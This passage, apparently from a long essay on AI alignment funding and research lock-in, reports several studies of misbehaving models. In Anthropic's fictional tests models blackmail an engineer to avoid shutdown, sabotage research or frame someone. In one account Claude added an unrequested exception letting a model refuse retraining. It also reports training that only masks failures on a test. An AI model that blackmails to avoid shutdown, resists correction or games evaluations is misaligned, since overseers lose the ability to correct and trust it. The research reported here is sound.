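These figures, from NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (2025), show the change since 1930 compared with other subjects. Money had a much more lasting effect on new subjects than on established ones. Gross and Sampat attribute this to what the programme left behind, such as research tools, promising drugs, skilled teams and new basic knowledge. Alignment is a young field, so a crash programme could help it greatly, and could also have an unusually large influence on its direction.

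As with the patents, some of the growth might have happened without the programme. Scientists had only recently purified penicillin when the war effort took it up, and a discovery like that attracts researchers by itself. The NIH also took over the programme's remaining contracts and went on funding medical research. However, research on malaria drugs, which the programme also funded, rose sharply during the war and then fell back.

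In at least one important case, the medical programme also supported an alternative to the approach it favoured. Its managers thought chemists would probably have to synthesise penicillin to make enough of it, and they spent heavily on that. Synthesis failed, but the programme had also helped companies grow penicillin from mould, and by 1944 there was enough for the armed forces.

None of these studies measures how much research the war displaced, although Gross and Sampat think it probably ended some lines of work. The Covid pandemic provides a rough, short-term measure of displacement. Gross and Sampat cite an estimate that companies and universities started about 5% fewer clinical trials for other diseases while they were working on Covid. That is a modest loss for such a large effort, but it is weak evidence about a small field, where a programme might hire a large share of the experts.

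### A rapid rise and a sudden stop

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the NIH's budget of about $14 billion. Congress and the Bush administration then kept it nearly flat, so inflation reduced its real value. This episode is a useful test of what happens when research funding grows very quickly and then stops growing. It wasn't a crash programme, though, because the NIH lets scientists propose their own projects and pays for work on almost every disease.

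*Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the funding increase produced no dramatic outpouring of high-quality research and made some problems worse, especially for younger researchers. *What if Congress doubled R&D spending on the physical sciences?* (Van Reenen and Freeman, 2009) likewise found that the rise and the slowdown in funding together caused "substantial adjustment problems" in the market for researchers.

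A budget freeze can feel like a cut. Suppose an agency supports 1,000 projects with four-year grants. In a normal year 250 grants end, so it can make 250 new awards. It then expands by 200 projects a year for five years. In each of the first four years it makes 450 awards, 250 to replace old grants and 200 for growth. In the fifth year, the 450 grants from the first year end, so it makes 650 awards and reaches its target of 2,000 projects. If the budget then stays level, the agency can make only 450 awards the next year, 31% fewer, although it is spending as much as before.

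The universities have hired people and built laboratories on the assumption that grants would keep coming. People who have just finished training are at a disadvantage in competing for the remaining grants against established scientists with long lists of results. Losing these newcomers is bad for a field where lock-in is a concern, because they have the least invested in existing methods. Van Reenen and Freeman argue that funders should favour younger researchers because they will use what they learn for longer.

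The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from a single doubling of the NIH budget, with no comparison case. Scientific careers were already difficult before 1998, and good research often takes more than five years to produce results. The warning about sudden changes in funding is still convincing because it depends mostly on arithmetic. A crash programme would probably have the same problem, since politicians may lose interest after its deadline passes.

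### Large grants and powerful scientists

A director also has to decide how many people should share the money. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013), by Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie, compared the grants of Canadian university researchers in three disciplines with the impact of their papers. Researchers with larger grants had more impact in total but less per dollar. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen reviewed 20 years of similar work in *Concentration or Dispersal of Research Funding?* (2020), and many of the studies they found had similar results.

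If doubling a researcher's grant raised output by half, for example, two researchers with $100,000 each would produce a third more than one researcher with $200,000. But papers and citations are crude measures of output, and a large grant may pay for a machine or a clinical trial that no number of small grants could replace. These studies also concern ordinary grants, and they measure how much research the money produced, not how many different approaches it sustained.

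The OSRD gave more than a third of its money to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the California Institute of Technology. Gross and Sampat explain that this was partly necessary. Every part of a radar set has to work with the others, so it helped to have the engineers in one place. The search for malaria drugs was easy to divide because different chemists could test different compounds. Gross and Sampat describe a trade-off between a higher average and a better chance of an unusual success. By that reasoning, a funder should concentrate money when the work can't be divided and spread it when nobody knows where the answer will come from.

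Influence can be concentrated as well as funding. A leading scientist can dominate a subject through students, collaborators, and influence over journals and grants. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. Because the deaths were premature, they probably didn't coincide with an area becoming ready for new ideas, which makes them an unusually good way to study a leading scientist's effect on a field.

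Azoulay and colleagues found that after a star scientist died, the scientist's collaborators published far less in the area, while other researchers published 8.6% more on average. The extra papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and many of their authors had not worked in the area before. However, outsiders tended to stay away if the star's allies still controlled the area.

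This is good evidence that prominent people can keep newcomers out without meaning any harm. It is less clear how far this applies to a crash programme. A programme's director would control far more money than a typical star scientist, which suggests a larger effect. But the director could also use that money to bring outsiders in, and governments can replace a director without waiting for them to die.

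### When sharing results loses the better method

Even a field with no dominant scientist can settle on the wrong method if everyone learns the same thing at the same time. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this with a model in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). Each scientist in the model works on whichever of two methods looks better, sees some colleagues' results, and then chooses again. Scientists who see everyone's results usually find the better method faster, but they are more likely to wrongly abandon it.

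To see why, suppose four scientists are choosing between two methods. They know that method A works half the time. Method B works 60% of the time, but they know only that its success rate is either 60% or 40%. All four start out thinking that B is probably better, and each tries it five times. A success is 1.5 times as likely at a 60% rate as at a 40% rate, so each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5.

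In this run, B is unlucky and succeeds in only eight of the 20 trials. The table shows each scientist's confidence that B is better. In the last column, each scientist hears only from the people listed directly above and below them.

| Scientist | At the start | Successes out of five | After hearing from everyone | After hearing from neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 55% | 1 | 19% | 10% |
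| Jon | 60% | 1 | 23% | 16% |
| Kate | 67% | 3 | 28% | 57% |
| Luis | 75% | 3 | 37% | 87% |

If everyone shares results, all four conclude that B is probably worse and switch permanently to A, like the director in Cowan's bandit problem. If they share results only with their neighbours, Ines and Jon give up on B but Kate and Luis keep trying it. If B then succeeds at its average rate of three in every five trials, Jon returns to B after five more rounds because of Kate's results, and Ines returns six rounds later because of Jon's.

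The chance that all four abandon B after the first round is about 5.7% if everyone shares and 0.9% if they talk only to their neighbours. But they also learn more slowly if they talk only to their neighbours. If B has average luck from the start, Ines becomes 99% sure of it after three rounds with full sharing, but needs six rounds in the row.

Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) applies this to stomach ulcers. Some doctors had suspected that bacteria caused them, but in 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. Zollman also found that stubbornness can have the same benefit as poor communication. If Luis had started out 91% sure of B, he would still have been 66% sure after hearing all the bad results,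 and his further trials could have changed the others' minds. But stubborn scientists who also rarely hear from each other may take far too long to agree.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested how far the result holds by varying the number of scientists, the number of trials in each round and the difference between the two methods. Limited communication helped only in a small part of the range, where there were few scientists, few trials and little difference between the methods. Elsewhere, fully connected groups almost always found the better method, and found it sooner. Likewise, if each of the four scientists above ran 50 trials in the first round instead of five, the chance that full sharing would make them all abandon B would fall from 5.7% to about 0.1%.

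Other philosophers have changed the model's assumptions. Frey and Šešelja let scientists criticise each other's theories and found that the effect of communication depended heavily on the circumstances. Zollman's model therefore doesn't prove that a crash programme should keep its teams apart. Going by the model, separation might do more good than harm when a few people are comparing similar methods using weak evidence. Philip Abelson's Navy-funded work on thermal diffusion, which the Manhattan Project had rejected, was a little like this.

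## Is alignment research prone to lock-in?

A method keeps its head start only if work on it makes further work on it easier or more rewarding. Alignment research has several sources of these increasing returns, but it has little of the expensive, specialised equipment that made reactors and railways hard to change.

### Tools, people, reviewers and access

Interpretability researchers quickly build on each other's tools. In 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team introduced the J-lens, which picks out the concepts a model is using partway through a calculation. It measures how small changes in the middle of the network would affect what comes later, and averages the results over many positions in a text. A refinement called the R-lens followed. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. It incorporates the R-lens improvement, discards many of the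 noisy measurements, and can replace the original J-lens without further changes. Researchers with a quite different idea for reading a model now have to compete with a tool that others have already improved twice.

Shared tests attract work in the same way. In 2025 Anthropic published fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. By June 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind were using the blackmail scenario to study Gemini models, as Engels and Nanda reported in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026). A common test lets companies compare results, but it also draws effort towards failures that researchers already know how to measure.

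Training programmes pass on the methods of the people who run them. Kola Ayonrinde led work on the J++ lens as a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and researchers trained this way will teach the same methods to others. This matters because the field is small. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that 30 to 60 researchers worked full-time on "pragmatic" interpretability, which applies fairly simple tools to practical safety problems. A government could double that workforce by hiring about 50 people.

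Reviewers can give the leading approach a further advantage. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) argues that reviewers trained in established methods are sceptical of unfamiliar ones, and that funders want preliminary results, which established methods can supply more easily. Interpretability researchers already disagree about what reviewers should ask for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team would measure its progress by experiment, using proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a future safety problem. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to evaluating interpretability by such measures. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world.

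Proxy tasks protect researchers from fooling themselves, so a panel would have good reason to ask for one. But a theorist might not have one, and a panel of people who use proxy tasks could reject the theorist even if it had no prejudice against theory.

Many experiments also require access that only an AI company can give. For *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers retrained Claude models, in some cases starting from the version from before any safety training. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, has announced a pilot of "embedded evaluations" with OpenAI, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic helped write Apollo's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). OpenAI has also discussed buying or partnering with the interpretability company Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research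 that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

Companies will give model access to groups whose work they find useful. Those groups can then produce results on the latest models, which helps them raise money and recruit. A public programme could weaken this cycle by getting other researchers access. But if it put the only accessible models in a government data centre, as Hammond's plan might, the officials who decided whom to admit would have much the same power as the companies.

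### When a method becomes a requirement

Official standards could make a popular method compulsory. In September 2026 six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House agreement on independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the White House set in early December.

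| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own group to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

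A company will have only a month between announcing its plan and adopting minimum standards, which is enough time to write down what it already does but hardly enough to develop and test an alternative. A company that monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before answering might set a minimum standard for that kind of monitoring, and its auditor would then hire people who could check it. If a safety team later wanted to inspect the model's internals instead, it would have to show that the new method satisfied rules written for the old one. Developers of sodium-cooled reactors had a similar problem with regulations about water pipes.

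Such a standard could quickly become outdated. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

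The White House timetable is still a weak form of lock-in. The commitments are voluntary, the companies will set their own internal standards, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Six companies could adopt six different standards, which would preserve more variety than a single rule. The risk would be greater if officials later wrote one company's standard into law or made it a condition for government contracts.

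Secrecy would make a bad standard harder to correct, because researchers can't object that a test favours one method if they don't know what the test is. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### What makes it easier to change direction

Alignment researchers have little specialised equipment. They can use the same computers to train a model on feedback, examine its internals or run a debate between two models. By contrast, the Manhattan Project's gaseous diffusion plant could do little except enrich uranium.

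Two leading interpretability teams have shown that researchers can change direction quickly. Within about a year, Google DeepMind's team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models to working on more immediate safety problems. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that one influence was Anthropic's research into whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026. Its team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand models fully, but now focuses more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

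However, both teams moved in the same direction, so complete reverse-engineering lost some of its strongest support at two companies. Adopters in Arthur's model keep whatever they choose, whereas researchers can leave a failing method, which makes lock-in less likely. But researchers can also abandon a promising method together when fashions change.

Open publication helps people outside the leading laboratories keep other approaches going. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code for the J++ lens and an online demonstration using one of the Qwen models, which anyone can download, so a sceptic can check the tool without Anthropic's permission. Publication can make the leading method easier to criticise, but it can also strengthen that method's lead, because a free tool that already works is a good reason to use it.

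AI companies can also change course because they release new models often. They can revise their training methods every few months, whereas a nuclear plant may run for decades. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the blackmail test, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it did not use those dilemmas to train any other released model. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve their safeguards gradually along with their models. This works as long as they notice failures and can recover from them.

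A new model can still inherit habits from an older one, because developers often train it on answers written by an older "teacher" model. Engels and Nanda studied Gemini's tendency to blackmail people in a fictional scenario and to become confused about the date. They found that removing examples of unwanted behaviour from the training data often worked surprisingly poorly. For some small sets of questions, having a different teacher write the answers got rid of the problem, but deleting the questions did not. A company that adopts a new approach may therefore need to replace the teacher too.

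This inheritance can also be useful, because once developers have trained a teacher to behave well, they can pass the behaviour on more easily. That gives a successful method another source of increasing returns and puts rival methods at a further disadvantage.

### AI research agents

AI agents could make it much cheaper to start a new line of research. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for 10 kinds of alignment failure, such as violating people's privacy. Working on one failure at a time, it found changes that improved the benchmark scores for all 10 without making the models less capable.

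Anthropic also released the software that runs these agents. A small group with an unpopular idea could therefore do more of the early work itself, without persuading a dozen specialists to join. A neglected approach would then depend less on having the trained people and shared tools that its rival has built up.

But Claude had benchmark scores to improve, and agents are harder to use on an approach with no agreed measure of success. AI can help theorists prove a theorem, but someone still has to decide whether the theorem describes a real AI system. Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluations are only proxies for real misbehaviour and that it did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

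Mabrok argues more broadly that AI could deepen lock-in by making established methods more productive. A team would then give up more results by trying something else. For example, if a team gets four useful results per person-year from its usual approach and needs 15 person-years to give a new one a fair test, it gives up 60 results to run that test.

| Effect of AI agents | Person-years to test the new approach | Results per person-year from the usual approach | Results given up |
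|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 15 | 4 | 60 |
| Both kinds of work become ten times faster | 1.5 | 40 | 60 |
| Usual work becomes ten times faster, new work three times | 5 | 40 | 200 |

In the last case, testing the new approach takes a third as much labour but means giving up more than three times as many results. An established team therefore has less reason to try it, while a newcomer, who has no usual approach to give up, can test it with less labour. Mabrok's fear is therefore most convincing if the same established teams control the money and the agents. A funder that set aside a fixed sum for newcomers would get more experiments for that money than before.

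Mabrok also gives reasons to expect AI to help people escape lock-in. AI systems have learned from accounts of abandoned ideas as well as successful ones, so they could match a forgotten method with a current problem. Mabrok adds that they have no career or grant to protect. But their training can give them preferences and blind spots, which could have a similar effect.

Ryan Lundqvist may have found an example while using Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare training documents. The documents were meant to make a model strongly corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction even in extreme cases. Lundqvist writes in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (2026) that Claude added an unrequested exception allowing a model to refuse to carry out changes it found abhorrent. The technique had worked for other unintuitive beliefs, but it then failed completely on tests of whether the model would consent to objectionable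 retraining. Lundqvist calls the evidence highly anecdotal. But if nobody had checked the documents, a researcher might have dropped the technique because of a mistake in the experiment.

AI reviewers can have blind spots too. When Kutasov and colleagues used one of Anthropic's own scoring models to select training examples, the results were worse than when they used another AI judge. They think the scoring model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how to behave in the situations those examples covered. If many laboratories relied on similar models to review research, they might all make the same mistake.

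### Which training carries over?

Anthropic's experiments also show how easily a programme could choose the wrong training method. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of the tests on average. They then tried several kinds of extra training, measuring the amount in tokens (words or pieces of words).

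| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explained the reasons for behaving well | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

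Training on the advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on situations resembling the test. This is surprising because the model was only talking to users in the advice examples, while in the tests it had to act for itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution.

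Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test had a more serious weakness, because it reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the original scenario, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The researchers warn that this kind of training can make a problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it.

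If a crash programme in 2025 had promised to eliminate blackmail in that scenario within a year, its managers could have adopted direct training, met their target and announced a success. Anthropic discovered the weakness because it had other tests and kept training new models. A programme with one official test and a fixed deadline might not have found it.

Other methods generalised better. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents looked nothing like the test. But these results come from one company's older models. Seven months later, in December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

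The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found some training that carries over to new situations, while Lindsey describes how often other training does not. Researchers still can't reliably predict whether training will carry over until they test it. Apollo Research notes that people mostly use qualitative arguments to explain why a trait becomes more or less common during training, and it is trying to measure the causes with a new mathematical framework. A director who had to choose one training method today would have useful evidence, but no established theory of when that method would work.

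Researchers also disagree about how much of the problem remains. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job after deciding that current strategies would be enough, according to Transformer. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, now puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 5–8%, down from 40–50%. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). Leike told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet truly superhuman.

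This disagreement affects what a programme should fund. If current methods will keep working, the programme should improve them and apply them more carefully. If they will fail once people can no longer judge a model's work, it should pay for methods that may look unnecessary on today's models. Success with current systems doesn't show which side is right, because both expect it.

### Wentworth's case against public money

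John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, said in an online debate that he would prefer no funding to public funding. He imagines a government spending $100 billion a year on alignment. The money would attract people whose projects had little to do with the real problem, and they would soon make up more than 90% of the field. Politicians who could not judge the work would defer to the experts, most of whom would be these newcomers.

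Wentworth thinks that typical researchers influence a field's standards more than the best ones do. The best psychologists could recognise weak studies, he says, but such studies still became popular because most of their colleagues could not. Good research would still exist in such a field, but funders and new researchers would struggle to find it. He compares this to a folk tale in which a farmer ties a ribbon round a tree to mark buried gold, then returns to find a ribbon on every tree.

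A large programme could lock in the wrong approach even if it increased the amount of good research. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, of whom 60 can recognise good work, and the programme brings in 900 more, of whom 180 can. The number of good judges rises from 60 to 240, but their share falls from 60% to 24%. If officials choose three reviewers at random, the chance that most of them are good judges falls from about 65% to 15%. Officials could avoid this by choosing reviewers more carefully, but they would first have to know who the good judges were.

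Wentworth argues that alignment research differs from cancer research mainly in how well researchers can tell whether their work succeeds. Cancer researchers may waste a lot of money, but clinical trials eventually show which treatments work. Wentworth thinks alignment researchers have no equally good signal, so weak work could keep setting the field's standards.

His critics replied that the problem came from spending large sums on difficult questions, whoever provided the money. One argued that politicians don't have to understand a subject to fund it well, and pointed to pure mathematics in France, where the government pays for many secure research posts. French mathematicians had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, compared with 15 for the United States, which has about five times as many people.

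The example is good evidence for secure posts but weaker evidence about alignment. Mathematicians can check each other's proofs, so a bad argument is unlikely to become a standard. But an alignment paper can contain a valid proof about a situation that doesn't resemble any real AI system, as another participant pointed out. American mathematics also receives public money, so comparing the two countries does not isolate the effect of public funding.

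Another critic cited machine learning, a huge field that has made good progress with what the critic believed was mostly public funding. Its leading conferences reject about three-quarters of submitted papers, and researchers can usually tell by experiment whether a new method improves performance. The critic expected the same of interpretability and other experimental alignment research. Wentworth accepted that such work often gives researchers good feedback, but feared that people would crowd into it and neglect the most dangerous problems, which he thought were dangerous because researchers can't foresee them.

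The 2026 results give each side some support. Anthropic's separate audits exposed problems with a method that had looked excellent on the main test, so alignment researchers have some ground truth for current models. But the audits are also proxies, and Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Counting known failures is easier than showing that a future system won't fail in a new way. Wentworth's argument is therefore weaker for improving today's models than for preparing for much more capable ones.

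Wentworth also argued that the field's existing funders were better judges than politicians, because most had understood the problem well enough to take it seriously before it was popular. One critic, drawing on conversations with funders, replied that most decisions in AI safety seemed to rest on superficial markers rather than close study of the technical details. Early interest may once have been a useful filter, but it becomes less useful as the subject becomes well known and attracts money from people who have not studied it.

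Someone then asked Wentworth to name a kind of research that public funding would have prevented. He rejected the question because his complaint was that good work would be hard to find, not that it would go unfunded. This is consistent with his argument, but it makes the claim difficult to test, because outsiders can't easily tell a field whose good work is hard to find from one that has produced none.

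Wentworth also has a stake in how funders measure progress. *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes his research programme, which begins with fundamental confusions about agency and abstraction and eventually aims to find a suitable goal among an AI's internal concepts and redirect the system towards it. A panel that wanted quick experimental results would probably rate this poorly. He may be right that such panels overlook important work, but he would also gain if they changed their standards.

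Wentworth concluded that public funding would do more harm than good, in large part because he expected it to speed up the development of more powerful AI. He was much less sure about its effect on alignment research alone, where he was confident only that the benefits would be at least ten times smaller than the amount of money would suggest. His argument about weak research therefore doesn't by itself rule out a very large programme, and his firm opposition depends on the claim that funding would speed up AI development.

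### Is alignment one problem?

In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (Mind & Language, 2026), the philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung question whether there is a single problem for a programme to solve. They identify five assumptions that people often make about alignment, any of which may be false.

| Assumption | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| An AI is either aligned or not | A model might be honest with users but careless with their private data |
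| Alignment is a natural kind, one real category like a chemical element | Deception and carelessness might have little in common except that people dislike both |
| It is mainly a scientific and technical problem | People might disagree about whose wishes an AI should follow |
| It is realistically achievable | Researchers might never find a method that works for very capable systems |
| It has a clear, measurable definition | No test might be able to tell a director that the work is finished |

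The Manhattan Project had a much clearer goal, because its scientists could tell whether a bomb exploded. Some other writers share the philosophers' doubts. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* argues that neither an AI nor the human aims it should follow will stay fixed. *Alignment to What?* says that the field's engineering has advanced remarkably without any agreement on what AI should ultimately be aligned to. Dung argues in *Values in science and AI alignment research* that value judgements strongly influence alignment research and that researchers manage this influence badly. Dung thinks they should be more open about it and involve the public.

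These arguments don't rule out a large research programme. Operation Warp Speed produced vaccines without anyone defining health, and a government could likewise pay for research on deception or oversight without believing that the results would be a complete solution. Friederich and Dung also claim only that the five assumptions may be false.

But their objection matters to a crash programme, which needs a deadline and therefore some definition of success. If its managers defined alignment as passing a set of tests, they could entrench that definition even while funding many methods. Every team would have a reason to work on what the tests measured, and questions about whose wishes an AI should follow might receive no money because the tests didn't cover them.

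Friederich and Dung worry most that thinking of alignment as a Manhattan Project encourages people to develop and deploy AI faster than is responsible. A government that had spent billions of dollars would be under pressure to announce that it had solved alignment, and companies could use the announcement to justify releasing more powerful systems. Managers can drop a method that visibly fails, but would find it much harder to reopen a problem the government had declared solved.

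## Would the field stay more open without a government programme?

A crash programme could narrow alignment research, but so could the companies and charities that fund it now. The fair comparison is with the field these funders would produce without one. That field is changing quickly because philanthropic spending on AI safety has grown about sixfold in two years.

### Who pays for alignment research

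Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of this money pays for work other than alignment, such as Epoch AI's tracking of AI progress. But even half of $1 billion would exceed Fox's estimate of worldwide alignment spending in early 2025.

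Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. It will get $108 million, and another $52 million if its hiring goes well and it needs the computing power.

Irving and his colleagues want better reasons for confidence than good test results. They hope to prove, for example, that training models by having them debate each other would make unsafe behaviour acceptably rare, given enough time and data. Resolution's proofs would rest on assumptions about the training process and don't aim to cover real neural networks, so its engineers would then try to bring real training closer to what the proofs assume. Resolution is also investing heavily in AI agents that do mathematics and run experiments, because theory gives researchers an extra way to catch the agents' mistakes.

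The British government's new money is mainly for testing and security. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the AI Security Institute an extra £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, without setting aside a share for alignment. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts this at $161 million, almost exactly the size of the Resolution grant from one charity to one organisation. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards from Britain's Alignment Project, which does fund alignment directly. The project then had £27 million in total, or about $36 million, less than a quarter of the Resolution grant.

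Companies also fund research outside their own laboratories. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, partly to support conceptual work that people can do outside the company. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) describes a larger pledge for research at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College. Nvidia is offering computing capacity instead of cash, so the universities can't use it to pay mathematicians.

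| Funder | Commitment | What it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | More than $1 billion expected in 2026 | Technical safety, security and field-building, including Resolution |
| British government | Extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute | Testing, research and technical standards |
| Alignment Project partners | £27 million in total | 60 alignment projects in the first round |
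| Nvidia | $250 million of computing over five years | Safety of AI agents and security of open models |

These sums cover different periods, and the table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own alignment research. That spending is hard to measure even in principle, because training a chatbot not to deceive its users is both alignment research and product development.

### What researchers publish

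Published papers are more concentrated than this list of funders might suggest. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares safety research with AI ethics research, counts 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025.

| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests, and biological risk | 28 | 1.3% |
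| Everything else | 573 | 26.3% |

Three subjects account for 72% of the papers. But about 97% of them came from machine-learning and language-processing venues, where evidence usually comes from experiments. The count therefore probably misses work by many theorists, as well as research that companies and nonprofits publish themselves. It also combines six years of papers, so it can't show whether the field is getting narrower.

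The number of papers on a subject is also a poor guide to its funding. AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned, is one of four subjects with just 28 papers between them. Yet Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which helped pioneer AI control. A government that used the paper count to find neglected subjects might give control a large grant just after a charity had done so.

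A better reason to worry is that almost 94% of these papers relied on automated measurements, while about 1% studied people and 0.8% used data from AI systems in actual use. If automated tests are misleading about how models behave in ordinary use, research on interpretability and red-teaming could be wrong for the same reason, even though the two look like separate approaches.

### Why companies prefer methods that fit their models

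Resolution argues that most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. It warns that people who join a company to pursue a different approach may find it hard not to switch to urgent work on current systems. Resolution is recruiting researchers and raising money, so it has an interest in presenting itself as the alternative. But its founders have worked at several leading laboratories, and Google DeepMind's account of its strategy partly supports their argument.

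That account is by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They thought very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and wanted safety methods they could use at short notice, so they concentrated on ones that fit easily into the way companies already build models. They acknowledged that other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubted these would be ready in time. They also prioritised areas that already had experimental support, and left the new risks of superintelligence for later.

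This reasoning is sensible for a company that may need a safeguard next year. It also depends on the current way of building AI, which Shah and colleagues define broadly as using ever more computing power and data for learning and search. They give three reasons to expect this to remain dominant:

- It has a head start in expertise and investment. Companies have bought equipment and trained people for it, and a new method could not use either as efficiently.
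- As long as it keeps producing better models, investors have less reason to pay for alternatives.
- No alternative has shown similar promise or progress.

Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024, or about 1,100-fold over the eight years. Anyone proposing a very different kind of AI would have to compete with systems that have received this investment, even if the new kind were easier to make safe.

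Shah and colleagues describe ways of building AI, not approaches to alignment, but a method for reading or correcting today's neural networks benefits from the same investment, because researchers have models to work on and companies are ready to use the method. A safety method that requires a different kind of AI lacks both. David's typists faced a similar problem, since their skills were worth little without the right machine.

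The computer scientist Sara Hooker described a related advantage in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins this lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are one of her examples. Researchers had worked out the main ideas decades before they became practical, and graphics chips that companies had developed for other purposes suited them well. A safety method that runs efficiently on those chips has the same advantage over one that doesn't.

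Nvidia's pledge could add to this advantage by offering researchers more of the hardware that already favours neural networks. But theorists could also gain much more from free computing in Hammond's data centres than seemed likely in 2023, because Resolution plans to use some of its own computing budget for AI models that help with proofs.

The companies may still have chosen well. If advanced AI continues to come from neural networks, methods designed for them are probably the right ones to study. But those methods might all become obsolete together. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their plans will no longer be appropriate if a different way of building AI takes over.

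A government programme would not need to sell a product, so it would avoid one of these pressures. But a crash programme would still have a deadline, and DeepMind's main stated reason for choosing methods that fit existing models was a deadline. A director who had to deliver by 2030 might choose much the same methods even without a commercial motive.

### What markets leave alone

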